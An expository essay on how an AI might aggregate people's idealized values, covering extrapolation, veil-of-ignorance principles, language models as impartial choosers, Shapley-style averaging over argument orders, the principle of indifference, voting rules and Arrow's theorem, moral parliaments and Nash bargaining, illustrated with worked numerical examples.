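Advisers keep their own values, so they have a basis for choosing. But the test gives little guidance on the points where they disagree. Mara and Ivo would each urge the other to count everyone, to tell nobody falsehoods and not to rerun the procedure until it gave a result they liked. Mara would also like to recommend solitary deliberation, but Ivo would refuse.

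The same gap appears in Yudkowsky's example when he considers how far to extrapolate. His terrorists want to extrapolate to the values people would find obvious after long education and argument, because they expect everyone to have accepted Islam by then. Someone who expected their views to prevail only after more extrapolation would recommend going further. Yudkowsky applies the test only to projects cautious enough to fear being wrong, and he says he does not know whether even those would have anything left to fight over.

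The test also restricts what programmers may look at. If someone had to check the predicted outcome before the AI acted, Yudkowsky would advise the terrorists to put safeguards on this check, because he would not want them to discover that everyone ends up an atheist and then meddle. By his own test, he would have to accept similar safeguards, even if the outcome horrified him.

### Fair principles for AI

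Gabriel gives a political reason for choosing principles fairly rather than searching for the true moral theory. Even if someone found the true theory, she could not count on convincing others by evidence and argument, because reasonable people hold different views about value. Building her theory into powerful AI would therefore impose it on them. He considers three fairer approaches. We could rely on principles that people already endorse for different reasons, such as human rights, ask what principles people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, or combine their views through something like voting.

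Gabriel's veil hides people's moral beliefs as well as their social position. He thinks people behind it would probably want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he expects them to value human control, partly because they would still know they had their own lives to lead. They might also oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. In the strongest version of this view, an AI would not count as aligned unless it benefited the world's worst-off people. He expects them to choose different principles for a personal assistant, a commercial service and a system that helps to run schools or hospitals.

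People would want fewer accidents under any of the rules about risk. The prediction that they would give priority to the worst off is less secure because it depends on the unsettled dispute over P and Q. Someone who reasons from equal chances will accept a large gap if it raises the average.

Gabriel's principles limit what an AI may do but give little guidance on how to extrapolate anyone's values, which may be an advantage. He points out that a fully informed person who reasons well about means can still want to harm others, so an AI that followed informed preferences might need further constraints anyway. If people could agree on the constraints first, a poor choice of idealization procedure would do less damage.

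Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, criticize two common targets for AI: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both are incomplete as guidance for systems that many parties use in many settings, and that neither takes seriously the need to justify an AI's behavior to the people it affects, who hold different beliefs about value. They would instead align AI with whatever principles fair processes produce. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, similarly propose using impartial deliberation to identify principles for alignment.

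If an AI acts on idealized values that Ivo rejects, telling him that he would accept them after idealization does not justify the action to him, since he may dispute the procedure that yields this prediction. He has more reason to listen if someone can show him that nobody could tailor the choice of procedure to their own advantage, as a veil of ignorance is meant to ensure. But he can still ask why the procedure was chosen behind a veil, with a particular rule about risk, and not by a vote.

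### Language models as impartial choosers

People cannot forget who they are, so a wealthy person who tries to reason behind a veil still has a lifetime's experience of being wealthy. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that large language models might do better, because they have no class, race or biography of their own. A model draws on text by and about people with many identities, which Neuman calls a "view from everywhere", whereas Rawls sought impartiality by removing identities.

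Neuman also explains why a model might only sound impartial. It might average the opinions in its training text, or repeat the norms of the educated, English-speaking institutions that write much of it. Its developers might also have rewarded the language of fairness and inclusion. To distinguish these possibilities from real impartial reasoning, he proposes giving a model the same problem with no identity, with an assigned one such as employer or worker, and behind a veil. One version of the veil would tell the model that it has an equal chance of being each person.

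Neuman would also invent groups called the Orins, Belans and Taves, so that the model could not rely on associations with familiar ones. Another test would make a historically dominant group the worst off, to see whether the model still favored the group that usually gets sympathy. Neuman's abstract mentions data comparing people with models, but the paper describes test designs and reports no results.

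An impartial adviser should also give consistent answers. If a model's verdict on P and Q changed with the wording of the question, whoever wrote the question could choose the procedure. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) translates models' moral judgments into logical formulas and looks for conflicts among them. In one exchange about library funding, a model answers that favouring the busiest branches could be justified on utilitarian grounds because it serves more users.

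Developers would influence even a consistent model, because they decide whose writing goes into it. They could weight groups by population, vulnerability, expertise or past exclusion, or count them all equally, and Neuman thinks no weighting is neutral. He also warns that a model with lasting goals may become an interested party. The veil would then have to hide whether the chooser is human or machine, and someone would have to decide whether the machine's goals count among the interests at stake. Neuman would keep human welfare primary until there are stronger grounds for thinking AI systems have moral standing.

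## The mathematics of averaging over orders and advisers

An AI that could simulate Mara's reflection could run a thousand idealization procedures instead of picking one, and give each a share of influence over the result. Philosophers faced a similar situation decades ago, when they tried to define a person's good as what an idealized version of her would advise and found that she had more than one idealized version.

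### An ensemble of extrapolated selves

On ideal adviser theories, something is good for Mara if a fully informed, rational version of her would advise her to pursue it. The theories use this ideal version's advice rather than her own desires because the two versions have different needs. If Mara wants to see a film, she should look up when it starts. The ideal Mara already knows, so she has no wish to look it up, but she would advise Mara to.

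Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) raises four objections to such theories. First, Mara's outlook changes over time, so she has many ideal versions, and their advice may conflict. Second, Sobel thinks that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can spoil her judgment of another. The most plausible adviser would therefore live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a very different outlook may be a poor guide to what it was like. Third, the process might drive her mad. Fourth, an adviser used to near-perfection might conclude that ordinary Mara is so limited that she would be better off dead.

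Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, ask whether these objections also defeat "personal CEV", the extrapolation of a single individual. They suggest simulating many versions of Mara, extrapolated from several starting times along several paths of development, and letting some of them vote and trade in a parliament to combine their views into one. Each version would live only one life, so none would need amnesia. They concede that such a parliament might still look down on ordinary Mara and prefer her dead.

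In his reply beneath the article, Yudkowsky attributes that last worry to people's habit of judging outcomes as gains or losses from where they stand, with losses weighing about two to two and a half times as much as equal gains. From the ideal Mara's position, an ordinary life looks like an enormous loss. This habit can also produce circular preferences, so anyone extracting consistent values from Mara's choices would have to remove it anyway. He adds that the number of voices is limited only by what the hardware can model.

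That answers how many voices to include but not how much each should count. One reader of the article asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within one person when nobody accepts a parliament of people as the final authority on comparing different people's well-being. Muehlhauser and Williamson's partial answer is that their model is meant to estimate what Mara values, not to define it, so it can be rough. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of Sobel's argument, similarly finds that the argument depends on requiring an adviser who never errs. It cites a thesis by Stephen Campbell, who would compare lives in pairs and award points, accepting some imprecision as we do when we rank flavours of ice cream.

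Whether averaging helps depends on whether Mara has definite values independent of the procedure used to find them. If she does, and each simulated version of her reports them with some independent error, the average of many reports will be more accurate than most single ones, just as an average of many thermometer readings usually is. If her values are simply whatever a good procedure returns, as many subjectivists think, the reports have nothing independent to be accurate about, so averaging is one more procedure that needs its own defence.

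### Shapley's average over all orders

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved a related problem: how to divide credit among people who achieve something together when what each adds depends on who is already there. He imagined them arriving one at a time, credited each person with the amount by which the total rose on their arrival, and averaged these amounts over every possible order. With *n* people there are *n*! orders (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1). *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes the result as an unbiased measure of a player's expected worth to a coalition formed at random.

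The method works for arguments too. Suppose Mara gives nothing to charity. Argument a alone would persuade her to give 2% of her income, b alone would have no effect, and both together would bring her to 10%. If she hears a first, a adds 2 percentage points and b adds 8. If she hears b first, b adds nothing and a adds 10. Averaging over the two orders credits a with 6 points and b with 4.

Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives the general formula. The credit of player *i* is a sum over every group S that contains *i*:

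(|S| − 1)! × (*n* − |S|)! / *n*! × [v(S) − v(S without *i*)]

Here v(S) is what the group S achieves by itself and |S| is its size. The first factorial counts the orders in which the others in S can arrive before *i*, and the second counts the orders in which everyone else can arrive afterwards. For argument a, the groups are {a}, which contributes ½ × 2, and {a, b}, which contributes ½ × 10.

Shapley also reached this formula without mentioning orders, by proving that it is the only one satisfying a few axioms. Raut (1999) recounts that this approach gives the same formula as starting from equally likely orders. One of the axioms is symmetry, which requires that if two players swap names, their credits swap too, so a player's credit doesn't depend on their name.

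Without that axiom, the weights need not be equal. A weighted Shapley value gives each player a weight, draws the last arrival with chances proportional to the weights, then draws the next-to-last from those remaining in the same way, and so on. If a has weight 3 and b has weight 1, a comes last three quarters of the time and gets 8 of the 10 points of credit, leaving 2 for b. *Graph Value for Cooperative Games* studies groups that grow along the links of a network, as when current members bring in their friends. With a weaker symmetry axiom, many values satisfy the axioms, and choosing one usually means specifying a random ordering, which would correspond to an agreement among the players about how groups are likely to form.

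Arguments often have links of this kind, since one may make sense only to someone who has heard another. A larger difference from Shapley's problem is that the order can change Mara's endpoint. In the charity example she gives 10% whichever argument comes first, so the order affects only the credit each argument gets. Shapley's theorem does not cover the case where she hears a, b and c and her endpoint depends on the order. We can still average over every order there, as Shapley did, but equal weights need a separate justification.

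The table shows Mara's endpoints under four weightings. Hearing a before c still leads to X, while hearing c before a leads to Y, or to Z if b comes between them.

| Weighting | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on all six orders | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Argument a has weight 2, b and c have weight 1 | 1/3 | 5/12 | 1/4 |
| a and b always together, equal weight on the remaining orders | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
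| Equal weight on the endpoints | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The second row might suit a long and difficult argument that people tend to leave until last. The third would apply if a and b were chapters of the same book, so that Mara could hear them in either order but not with c between them. That leaves the orders abc, bac, cab and cba. Each row is defensible, and Y is the leading endpoint in one and ties for the lead in another.

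### More runs and better weights

Ten arguments can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways and twenty in about 2.4 quintillion, so an AI would have to sample some of the orders at random. If a share *p* of all orders leads to a given endpoint and the AI runs *N* randomly chosen orders, the standard error of its estimate of *p* is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. For a share of 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points with a thousand runs, 0.8 with four thousand, and 0.16 with a hundred thousand.

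More runs do not remove the effect of the weighting. If the AI samples from all six of Mara's orders, its estimate for Y will converge to 33.3%, and if it samples only from those that keep a and b together, it will converge to 25%. A hundred thousand runs would estimate either figure to within a fraction of a point, but the 8.3-point gap between them would remain. A company could truthfully report that its ensemble supports X with a tiny margin of error, but that margin would not measure whether the ensemble was sensible.

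Muehlhauser and Williamson warn that if most of the lives a person like Mara could lead would drive her insane, a parliament with randomly chosen members might produce a "vote by the mad". Enlarging the parliament would not help. If 70% of the possible versions are mad, a parliament of ten will sometimes have a sane majority by luck, but a parliament of a thousand will almost certainly have between 650 and 750 mad members. To prevent this, somebody has to exclude the mad members or reduce their weight, using a standard of sanity that does not come from the ensemble.

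### Equal weight on what?

The usual defence of equal weights is the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities the same probability when nothing favours one over another. It seems plainly right for a die, because everyone would count the same six faces. But Mara's possibilities can be counted as six orders or as three endpoints, and equal weights give different results in each case.

In 1889 the mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed that a probability can depend on how a "random" choice is made. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. Choosing the chord's two ends at random on the circumference gives 1/3, because once one end is fixed, the other must land in the opposite third of the circumference. Choosing a random point along a radius and drawing the chord through it at right angles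 to the radius gives 1/2, because the point must lie in the inner half of the radius. Choosing the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle gives 1/4, because the midpoint must fall in a central disc with a quarter of the circle's area.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's version concerns a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If all lengths are equally likely, the probability that the next cube has a side of half a foot or less is 1/2. But such a cube has faces of a quarter of a square foot or less, out of a maximum of one, so if all areas are equally likely, the probability is 1/4. If all volumes are equally likely, it is 1/8.

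An ensemble of extrapolated selves would have the same problem even with a quantity as simple as time. Suppose simulated versions of Mara reflect for anywhere from one year to a hundred, and those who stop within ten years tend to reach X. If every length of time is equally likely, only about 9% of them stop that early. If they are as likely to stop between one and ten years as between ten and a hundred, half of them do.

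Starting times raise a similar problem. Suppose Mara is fifty and was religious from twenty to forty. Her religious starting points get two thirds of the weight if each adult year counts equally, but half if each outlook does.

### Attempts to repair the principle

The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued in 1973 that Bertrand's question has one answer after all. Because the question does not specify the circle's size or position, the answer should stay the same if the circle is slightly resized or moved. Only 1/2 meets this requirement. He also tossed broom straws onto a circle on the floor, and the lengths of the resulting chords fitted his solution.

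The same idea helps with the cubes. If the choice of feet or inches should not matter, ranges with equal ratios must get equal probability, so a side between a quarter and half a foot is as likely as one between half a foot and a foot. Length, area and volume then all give the same answer. But the method needs a smallest cube, because otherwise there are infinitely many halvings to share the probability. If the smallest side is an eighth of a foot, the chance of a side of half a foot or less is 2/3. If it is 1/1,024 of a foot, the chance is 9/10. So the answer depends on the lower limit, and nobody has a reason to choose one limit over another.

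Jaynes could also appeal to a physical process, since people can throw straws. No comparable process determines the order in which an idealized Mara would meet her arguments. Someone could require invariance under renaming the arguments, which gives the six orders equal weight, or invariance under renaming the endpoints, which gives each endpoint a third.

Jaynes also promoted a more general rule, maximum entropy, which chooses the most evenly spread probabilities that fit the known facts. When there are no facts, it gives equal weight to everything on the list and so repeats the disagreement between orders and endpoints. With facts, the disagreement can shrink. Suppose a survey found that people who meet these arguments hear a before c 80% of the time. Maximum entropy over orders then gives X 80%, Y 13.3% and Z 6.7%, while maximum entropy over endpoints gives 80%, 10% and 10%. The gap on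 Z falls from about 17 points to about 3. The survey would be excellent evidence for predicting what Mara will come to believe, but it is odd evidence for idealizing her, because the order in which people happen to hear arguments is one of the accidents that idealization was supposed to remove.

Another proposal is to favour simpler procedures by using a simplicity prior, which measures a procedure by the length in bits of the shortest program that carries it out and halves its weight for each extra bit. If solitary deliberation takes 100 bits and deliberation with one's family takes 105, solitary deliberation gets 2⁵ = 32 times the weight. But program length depends on the programming language, or reference machine. In a language with a built-in command for family deliberation, family deliberation might take only 95 bits and get 32 times the weight of solitary deliberation. Changing languages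 provably alters lengths by no more than a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. If that number is 50, the relative weights of two procedures can still change by a factor of a quadrillion.

The choice of language matters less for prediction, because enough data will outweigh the starting weights. Yudkowsky's reply uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction with such a prior, to model how an AI should learn to predict a person's decisions. That seems reasonable, since the AI can check its predictions against the decisions people make. But no data can show that solitary deliberation was the right way to idealize Mara, so the choice of language continues to matter. Simplicity is also not obviously a merit here, since a procedure that stops after the first argument is simpler than one that includes all three.

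Using a set of priors avoids choosing a single weighting. The AI keeps every weighting that seems reasonable and acts when they all agree. Suppose, for now, that all three endpoints measure gains and losses in the same units. A library gains 2 if we judge it by X and loses 1 if we judge it by Y or Z. Across the four rows of the table, X's share runs from 1/3 to 1/2, so the library's average value runs from 0 to 0.5 and is never negative. A dam gains 3 by Z and loses 1 by X or Y. Its average value runs from −1/3 to +1/3, so the weightings disagree and the rule doesn't settle whether to build it.

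This removes some arbitrariness, since people who disagree about the four rows can build the library without resolving their disagreement. They must still choose which weightings belong in the set and what to do about the dam. If the set contains every possible weighting, an action passes only when every endpoint approves, which is the unanimity rule.

### Procedures that multiply

Equal weights favor whoever lists an option several times, as the lottery did when Mara's allies entered three versions of solitary deliberation against one of family deliberation. This can also happen unintentionally. A list compiled from philosophy books will contain many versions of whatever philosophers have written most about, and each refinement adds to those versions' combined weight.

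Arguments can be duplicated, just as procedures can. Mara ends at X if she hears a before c. If the list also includes a restatement of a, and hearing either version before c is enough, then c comes first of the three in only a third of random orders, so X's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. With ten versions of a, it rises to 10/11. Every order still has equal weight, so the procedure looks as fair as before, but the person who wrote the list has almost decided the result.

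One remedy is to give similar procedures less weight. Each pair gets a similarity score from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), and each procedure's weight is proportional to 1 divided by the sum of its similarities to everything on the list, itself included. Three exact copies of solitary deliberation then share the weight of one, and family deliberation keeps its half. If the three versions instead have a similarity of 0.5 to each other and 0 to family deliberation, each has a sum of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 and so a weight of ½, against 1 for family deliberation. Together they get 60% of the total weight. If they are unrelated, they get 75%.

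The rule works perfectly against exact copies and makes crude list-stuffing much harder. For procedures that are similar but not identical, the result depends on who scores the similarity and how. Two procedures might use nearly the same method and reach opposite endpoints, or use very different methods and agree. Scoring by method keeps roughly equal weight on procedures, while scoring by result moves towards equal weight on endpoints, so choosing how to score similarity reopens the dispute over which of the two to weight equally.

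### What an average can combine

Even with agreed weights, the AI must decide what to average, because an endpoint is a set of values, not a number. It could try to blend the outcomes that the endpoints favour. This works when, for example, they differ over how much to spend on hospitals. But if one endpoint favours flooding a valley for a reservoir and another favours saving the valley's village, a half-full reservoir may drown the village and still supply too little water.

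Averaging the endpoints' ratings of each outcome avoids that result but requires a common scale. Expected utility theory can give every endpoint a numerical scale, but each scale has its own zero and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. Changing the units for Ivo's satisfaction reversed the choice of procedure behind the veil of ignorance. The problem remains even when all the advisers are versions of Mara. Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that comparing the numbers one person assigns at different times is much like comparing the numbers of different people.

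A programmer could impose a common scale. One method rescales every endpoint's scores to run from 0 for its worst option to 10 for its best. Another gives every endpoint's scores the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a book about how to act when unsure which moral theory is right, devotes a chapter to "variance voting", which uses the second method. Suppose the AI has four options, and X and Y have equal weight.

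| Option | Score by X | Score by Y | Sum on the 0–10 scale | Sum after equalizing variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 11 | 2.25 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 2.54 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1.27 |
| D | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2.00 |

A wins on the 0–10 scale, but B wins when the variances are equalized. X's scores are all at one extreme or the other, so they have the larger spread, and equalizing the variance shrinks them more. Near-copies can change the result here too. Adding two more versions of B to the list changes both spreads enough that A wins under equal variance, by 2.35 to 2.34. Either method is better than letting each endpoint's supporters choose their own units, since they would have an incentive to exaggerate. But people who lose under one method can object that the other would have favored them.

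Some endpoints do not fit on any such scale. If Z forbids lying whatever the consequences, the natural way to represent this is to give a lie an infinitely negative score. Any weight on Z, even one in a million, then makes the average score of every lie infinitely negative, and the other endpoints stop mattering whenever a lie is at issue. Capping the loss restores their influence, but it also sets an exact size at which a benefit justifies a lie, which Z rules out. Other endpoints may only rank outcomes, with no fact about how much better one is than the next. These endpoints provide no scores to average, but a ranking is enough to cast a vote.

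## The mathematics of voting among divergent endpoints

Suppose an AI simulates nine versions of Mara, each reflecting along a different path, and lets them vote on which endpoint it should act on. Four end at X, three at Y and two at Z. Each version most wants the AI to act on its own endpoint and also ranks the other two.

| Number of selves | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
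| 4 | X | Z | Y |
| 3 | Y | Z | X |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

### One set of ballots, three winners

Under plurality voting, the option with the most first choices wins, so X wins with four. A runoff drops the option with the fewest first choices, which is Z. Its two supporters turn to Y, and Y beats X five to four. The Borda count gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. X and Y get 8 points each and Z wins with 11. Pairwise majority voting compares the options two at a time, and Z wins again, beating X five to four and Y six to three. Random dictatorship draws one self and enacts its first choice, so X has a 4/9 chance, Y 3/9 and Z 2/9.

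People who agree on every fact about these ballots could still disagree about which endpoint should win. X is the first choice of the most selves, but five of the nine rank it last, while Z is the first choice of the fewest and nobody ranks it last.

Plurality and Borda both give points for positions, and they differ only in how much a second place is worth. If a first place is worth 1 point, a second place *s* points and a last place 0, X gets 4 points, Y gets 3 + 2*s* and Z gets 2 + 7*s*. X wins if *s* is below 2/7, Z wins if it is above, and Y never wins. People who value a second place at a third of a first place and people who value it at nine tenths can therefore agree on Z.

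### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule has all the properties people would like. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, and we want a rule that turns any possible set of rankings into one consistent group ranking. Arrow showed that no such rule can meet all three of these conditions:

1. If every voter ranks one option above another, so does the group. This is the weak Pareto principle.
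2. The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.
3. No single voter's preferences always prevail.

Plurality breaks the second condition. It puts X ahead of Z by four first choices to two. If the three selves at Y moved Y from first place to last, Z would beat X by five to four, even though nobody had changed their mind about X and Z. Pairwise majority voting meets all three conditions but doesn't always produce a consistent ranking. If the four selves at X preferred Y to Z, and the two selves at Z preferred X to Y, X would beat Y by six to three, Y would beat Z by seven to two, and Z would beat X by five to four. Whoever chose the order of the votes could then choose the winner.

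The theorem covers all possible rankings, but the rankings of Mara's selves may never produce a cycle. Suppose that X, Z and Y differ only in how much weight they give to future generations, with X giving little, Z a moderate amount and Y a great deal. If the number of selves is odd and each prefers endpoints closer to its own, there can be no cycle, and the median self's endpoint beats every other in a pairwise vote. In the table above, the median self is the fifth from either end, and its endpoint is Z. So there is a good reason to choose Z if the selves disagree along one dimension. If they disagree about animals and honesty as well as future generations, there may be no median.

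### Honest ballots and the random dictator

Plurality also gives the two selves at Z a reason to lie. If they vote for Y, which they prefer to X, Y wins five to four. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that every non-random rule that can elect any of three or more options either rewards a dishonest ballot in some situation or lets one voter decide everything.

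Gibbard extended the result in 1977 to rules that use chance. Suppose that voters rank three or more options without ties, that no voter can gain by lying, and that an option cannot win if everybody ranks the same other option above it. The rule must then be a random dictatorship, with a fixed chance for each voter. If the rule treats all voters alike, their chances are equal. A self at Z who lies under this rule only gives her one-in-nine chance to an endpoint she likes less.

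The efficiency condition excludes some other honest rules. One such rule draws two of the three options at random and holds a majority vote between them. If all nine selves ranked X first, Z second and Y last, this rule would still elect Z a third of the time.

Random dictatorship can be wasteful in a different way. Suppose every self rates its first choice at 10, its second at 8 and its last at 0. The draw is worth about 6.2 to a self at X, 5.1 to a self at Y and 4.9 to a self at Z. Choosing Z outright would be worth 8, 8 and 10, so all nine selves would prefer it to the draw. Gibbard's condition doesn't exclude this waste, because no option is ranked below another by every self.

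Strategy-proofness matters less for simulated selves than for voters in an election, because an AI that has simulated a self's reflection can use its ranking directly without asking it to vote. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, similarly suggest that an imaginary parliament can avoid dishonest voting because its designer can stipulate how members behave. Without dishonest voting, the main reason Gibbard's theorem gives for preferring random dictatorship to, say, the Borda count no longer applies.

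Living people could still act strategically. If they knew that an AI would combine everybody's endpoints with a Borda count, the members of a movement might teach their children to regard the strongest rival view as the worst, so that the children's idealized selves would rank it last. This would achieve nothing under random dictatorship, which counts only first choices. Such strategies are hardly a worry if the AI is idealizing only Mara, but they could be a serious problem if the voters are billions of people who have years to prepare.

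### Borda's points and variance voting

The philosopher William MacAskill recommends the Borda count for someone who is unsure which moral theory is right. The theories act as voters, each weighted by her credence in it, the probability she gives it. His main reason, given in the interview *Will MacAskill on Normative Uncertainty*, is that becoming more confident in a theory should not produce a ranking of options that is worse according to that theory. He calls this condition Updating Consistency and says that very few voting systems satisfy it.

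A runoff violates it. Suppose that two selves are at X, four at Y and three at Z, with the same rankings as before. X has the fewest first choices and drops out, its supporters turn to Z, and Z beats Y by five to four. Now add two more selves at X. Z then has the fewest first choices and drops out, its supporters turn to Y, and Y beats X by seven to four, so the added selves have changed the winner from their second choice to their last.

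The Borda count's weakness is that its result depends on how the options are divided up. Suppose someone adds slightly worse versions of Y to the list of endpoints, and all nine selves rank them just below Y. One addition brings Y level with Z, and a second puts Y ahead. MacAskill's remedy is to give each option a size, called a measure. An option's score from each voter is then the total size of the options ranked below it minus the total size of those ranked above it. If X and Z each take up a third of the total, and all the versions of Y share the remaining third, Y gains less from each addition.

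| Worse versions of Y on the list | Plain Borda, Y against Z | Borda with sizes, Y against Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 to 11 | −0.67 to 1.33 |
| 1 | 17 to 17 | 0.83 to 1.33 |
| 2 | 26 to 23 | 1.33 to 1.33 |
| 3 | 35 to 29 | 1.58 to 1.33 |

In this example, the sizes delay the change of winner but do not prevent it. Exact copies of Y, which every self would rank equal to Y, would make no difference. Someone also has to decide that the versions of Y belong together and should share a third. This is much the same judgment as the one needed to score procedures for similarity in an ensemble.

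*Moral Uncertainty* uses the Borda approach for theories that only rank options, and variance voting for theories whose scores have no common unit. The two methods agree when every self's second choice is halfway between its first and its last. But suppose the four selves at X think Z is almost as bad as Y and score the endpoints 10 for X, 1 for Z and 0 for Y, while the others give their second choices 5. Borda still elects Z, because the rankings haven't changed. Variance voting gives Y 9.8, Z 9.5 and X 8.9, so Y wins. If the strengths of the selves' preferences are meaningful, that seems a good reason to use them.

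The Borda count and variance normalization can both go wrong over a series of decisions. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that methods which avoid comparing value across theories, including these two, sometimes recommend a sequence of choices that every theory considers worse than the opposite choices. Suppose three equally weighted selves vote separately on a dam, a road and a port. Each project benefits two of them by 1 and harms the third by 3, with a different self harmed each time. With only two options, both methods reduce to majority voting, so all three projects pass by two to one. Every self gains 2 in total and loses 3. A single vote on the whole package would reject it, but applying this solution generally would require the selves to consider all future decisions together.

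### Weights that depend on the option

All these methods keep each endpoint's weight fixed whatever the options are. Szabo and Modgil (*Accounting for Context*, 2025) argue that weights should vary with the circumstances. Their example is a small firefighting robot in a hospital in a country under military blockade. It can save either the insulin in the left room, which many diabetics may need, or an unconscious patient in the right room. One moral theory judges both choices by their predicted consequences and scores the left room 1 and the right room 0. A second theory judges the right room by a rule about saving lives but has to predict consequences for the left, and it scores the left room 4 and the right room 3.

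The theories start with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The robot doesn't have enough computing power to predict the consequences well, so Szabo and Modgil multiply the weight of any theory that relies on prediction by 0.1 and rescale the weights to add up to 1. For the left room, both theories rely on prediction, so the weights remain 0.6 and 0.4 and the average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2. For the right room, only the first theory does, so the weights become about 0.13 and 0.87 and the average is 2.61. The robot goes right, although both theories prefer the left room.

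This violates the weak Pareto principle, Arrow's first condition. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of similar methods can also violate it, but they don't think this is necessarily a fault. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. At the University of California, Berkeley, men had a higher overall admission rate than women, even though women did better within departments, because women were more likely to apply to departments that rejected most applicants.

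The comparison explains the reversal but doesn't justify it. If the first theory's weight had stayed at 0.6 for both rooms, the left room would have won by 2.2 to 1.2. The robot goes right only because its score for the right room mostly reflects the more enthusiastic theory, while its score for the left room mostly reflects the less enthusiastic one. It seems better to lower the scores that rest on poor predictions, since the doubt is about the blockade rather than about morality. If that made the second theory prefer the right room, the theories would disagree and there would be no violation. The case for fixed weights is even stronger for Mara's selves. If all nine preferred one option to another, it would be very hard to explain to her why the AI had chosen the other.

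### Parliaments that bargain before they vote

No ballot captures the deals that voters might make. Bostrom (2009), in the blog post *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, proposed an imaginary parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for each other's support and then vote. A small group of delegates can win on an issue they care about a great deal by giving up influence on others.

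In an ordinary parliament, a party with 51% of the seats has no need to bargain. Bostrom proposes that delegates act as if a lottery would decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, so that every vote matters to everybody. Unknown to the delegates, the option with the most votes always wins, which avoids the drawbacks of an actual lottery. Newberry and Ord develop this version, which they call proportional chances voting, and settle the result by plurality. They say one advantage is that delegates need no common scale, because a theory's power depends only on its number of seats.

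Mara's nine selves can serve as delegates. Suppose again that each rates its second choice at 8 out of 10. One delegate for X and one for Y could agree that both will vote for Z. The X delegate loses 2 on her own vote but gains 8 on the other's, and the same is true for the Y delegate. Three such pairs can form, so Z gets eight votes and wins. The swap benefits both delegates whenever a second choice is worth more than half a first choice.

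If second choices are worth only 4, no swap is worthwhile. Each delegate votes for her own endpoint, and X wins with four votes to Y's three and Z's two, although five of the nine delegates rate it at 0. If the two delegates for Z had known that plurality would decide, they would have voted for Y and got 4. Keeping the rule secret protects a parliament from freak results, but it can also prevent a majority from uniting against an endpoint they rate at 0.

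It also seems hard to keep the vote-counting method secret from idealized selves. Arbital defines CEV in terms of what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, which includes how it will count the votes. The designers could use delegates who know less than the selves they represent, but would then have to decide what else to keep from the delegates.

Bargaining makes the outcome less sensitive to the weighting. Suppose endpoint X rates plan A at 10, plan B at 1 and a compromise at 6, while Y rates A at 1, B at 10 and the compromise at 6. If we average these scores, the compromise wins only when X's weight is between about 44% and 56%. In a parliament where delegates swap votes one for one, it wins whenever X has between 25% and 75% of the seats. People who disagree about whether X deserves 40% or 70% could therefore accept the same decision from the parliament.

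Newberry and Ord also suggest that some forms of the parliament could choose compromises that no average would select, but their preferred form wouldn't do so here. If both endpoints rated the compromise at 5, an even lottery between A and B would be worth 5.5 to each, so delegates who believed a lottery would decide the outcome would keep voting for their favourites.

Newberry and Ord admit that real parliaments differ from one another in almost every respect, so there is no accepted model to copy. Specifying a moral parliament completely may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government. Another approach is to calculate which deal reasonable bargainers would reach, without specifying the rules of debate.

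### Nash bargaining and the price of disagreement

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed such a solution for two people who can both gain from an agreement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply it to moral theories with unequal credences. Each theory has a utility *u* for every option and a utility *d* for the disagreement point, which is what happens if bargaining fails. With two theories of weight *p*₁ and *p*₂, the solution is the option, or mixture of options, that maximizes

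(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^*p*₂

An option is eligible only if no theory considers it worse than the disagreement point.

The formula has two useful properties. Multiplying all of Ivo's utilities by five raises every product by the same factor, so the same option wins and the parties don't need a common scale. Splitting a theory into two identical copies that share its weight doesn't change the result either, so there is no advantage in entering the same endpoint several times. Like the parliament, Nash bargaining often favours compromise. If two theories rate option A at 1 and 0, option B at 0 and 1, and option C at 0.7 each, C wins for any weights between 30% and 70%.

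However, the disagreement point has a large effect. Suppose X and Y have equal weight and bargain over 100 units of resources, with each unit worth the same to them. If failure would leave both with nothing, they get 50 each. If failure means that the AI does nothing, and X would still get 40 units' worth of what it wants while Y would get nothing, they split the 60 units they stand to gain equally, so X ends up with 70 and Y with 30.

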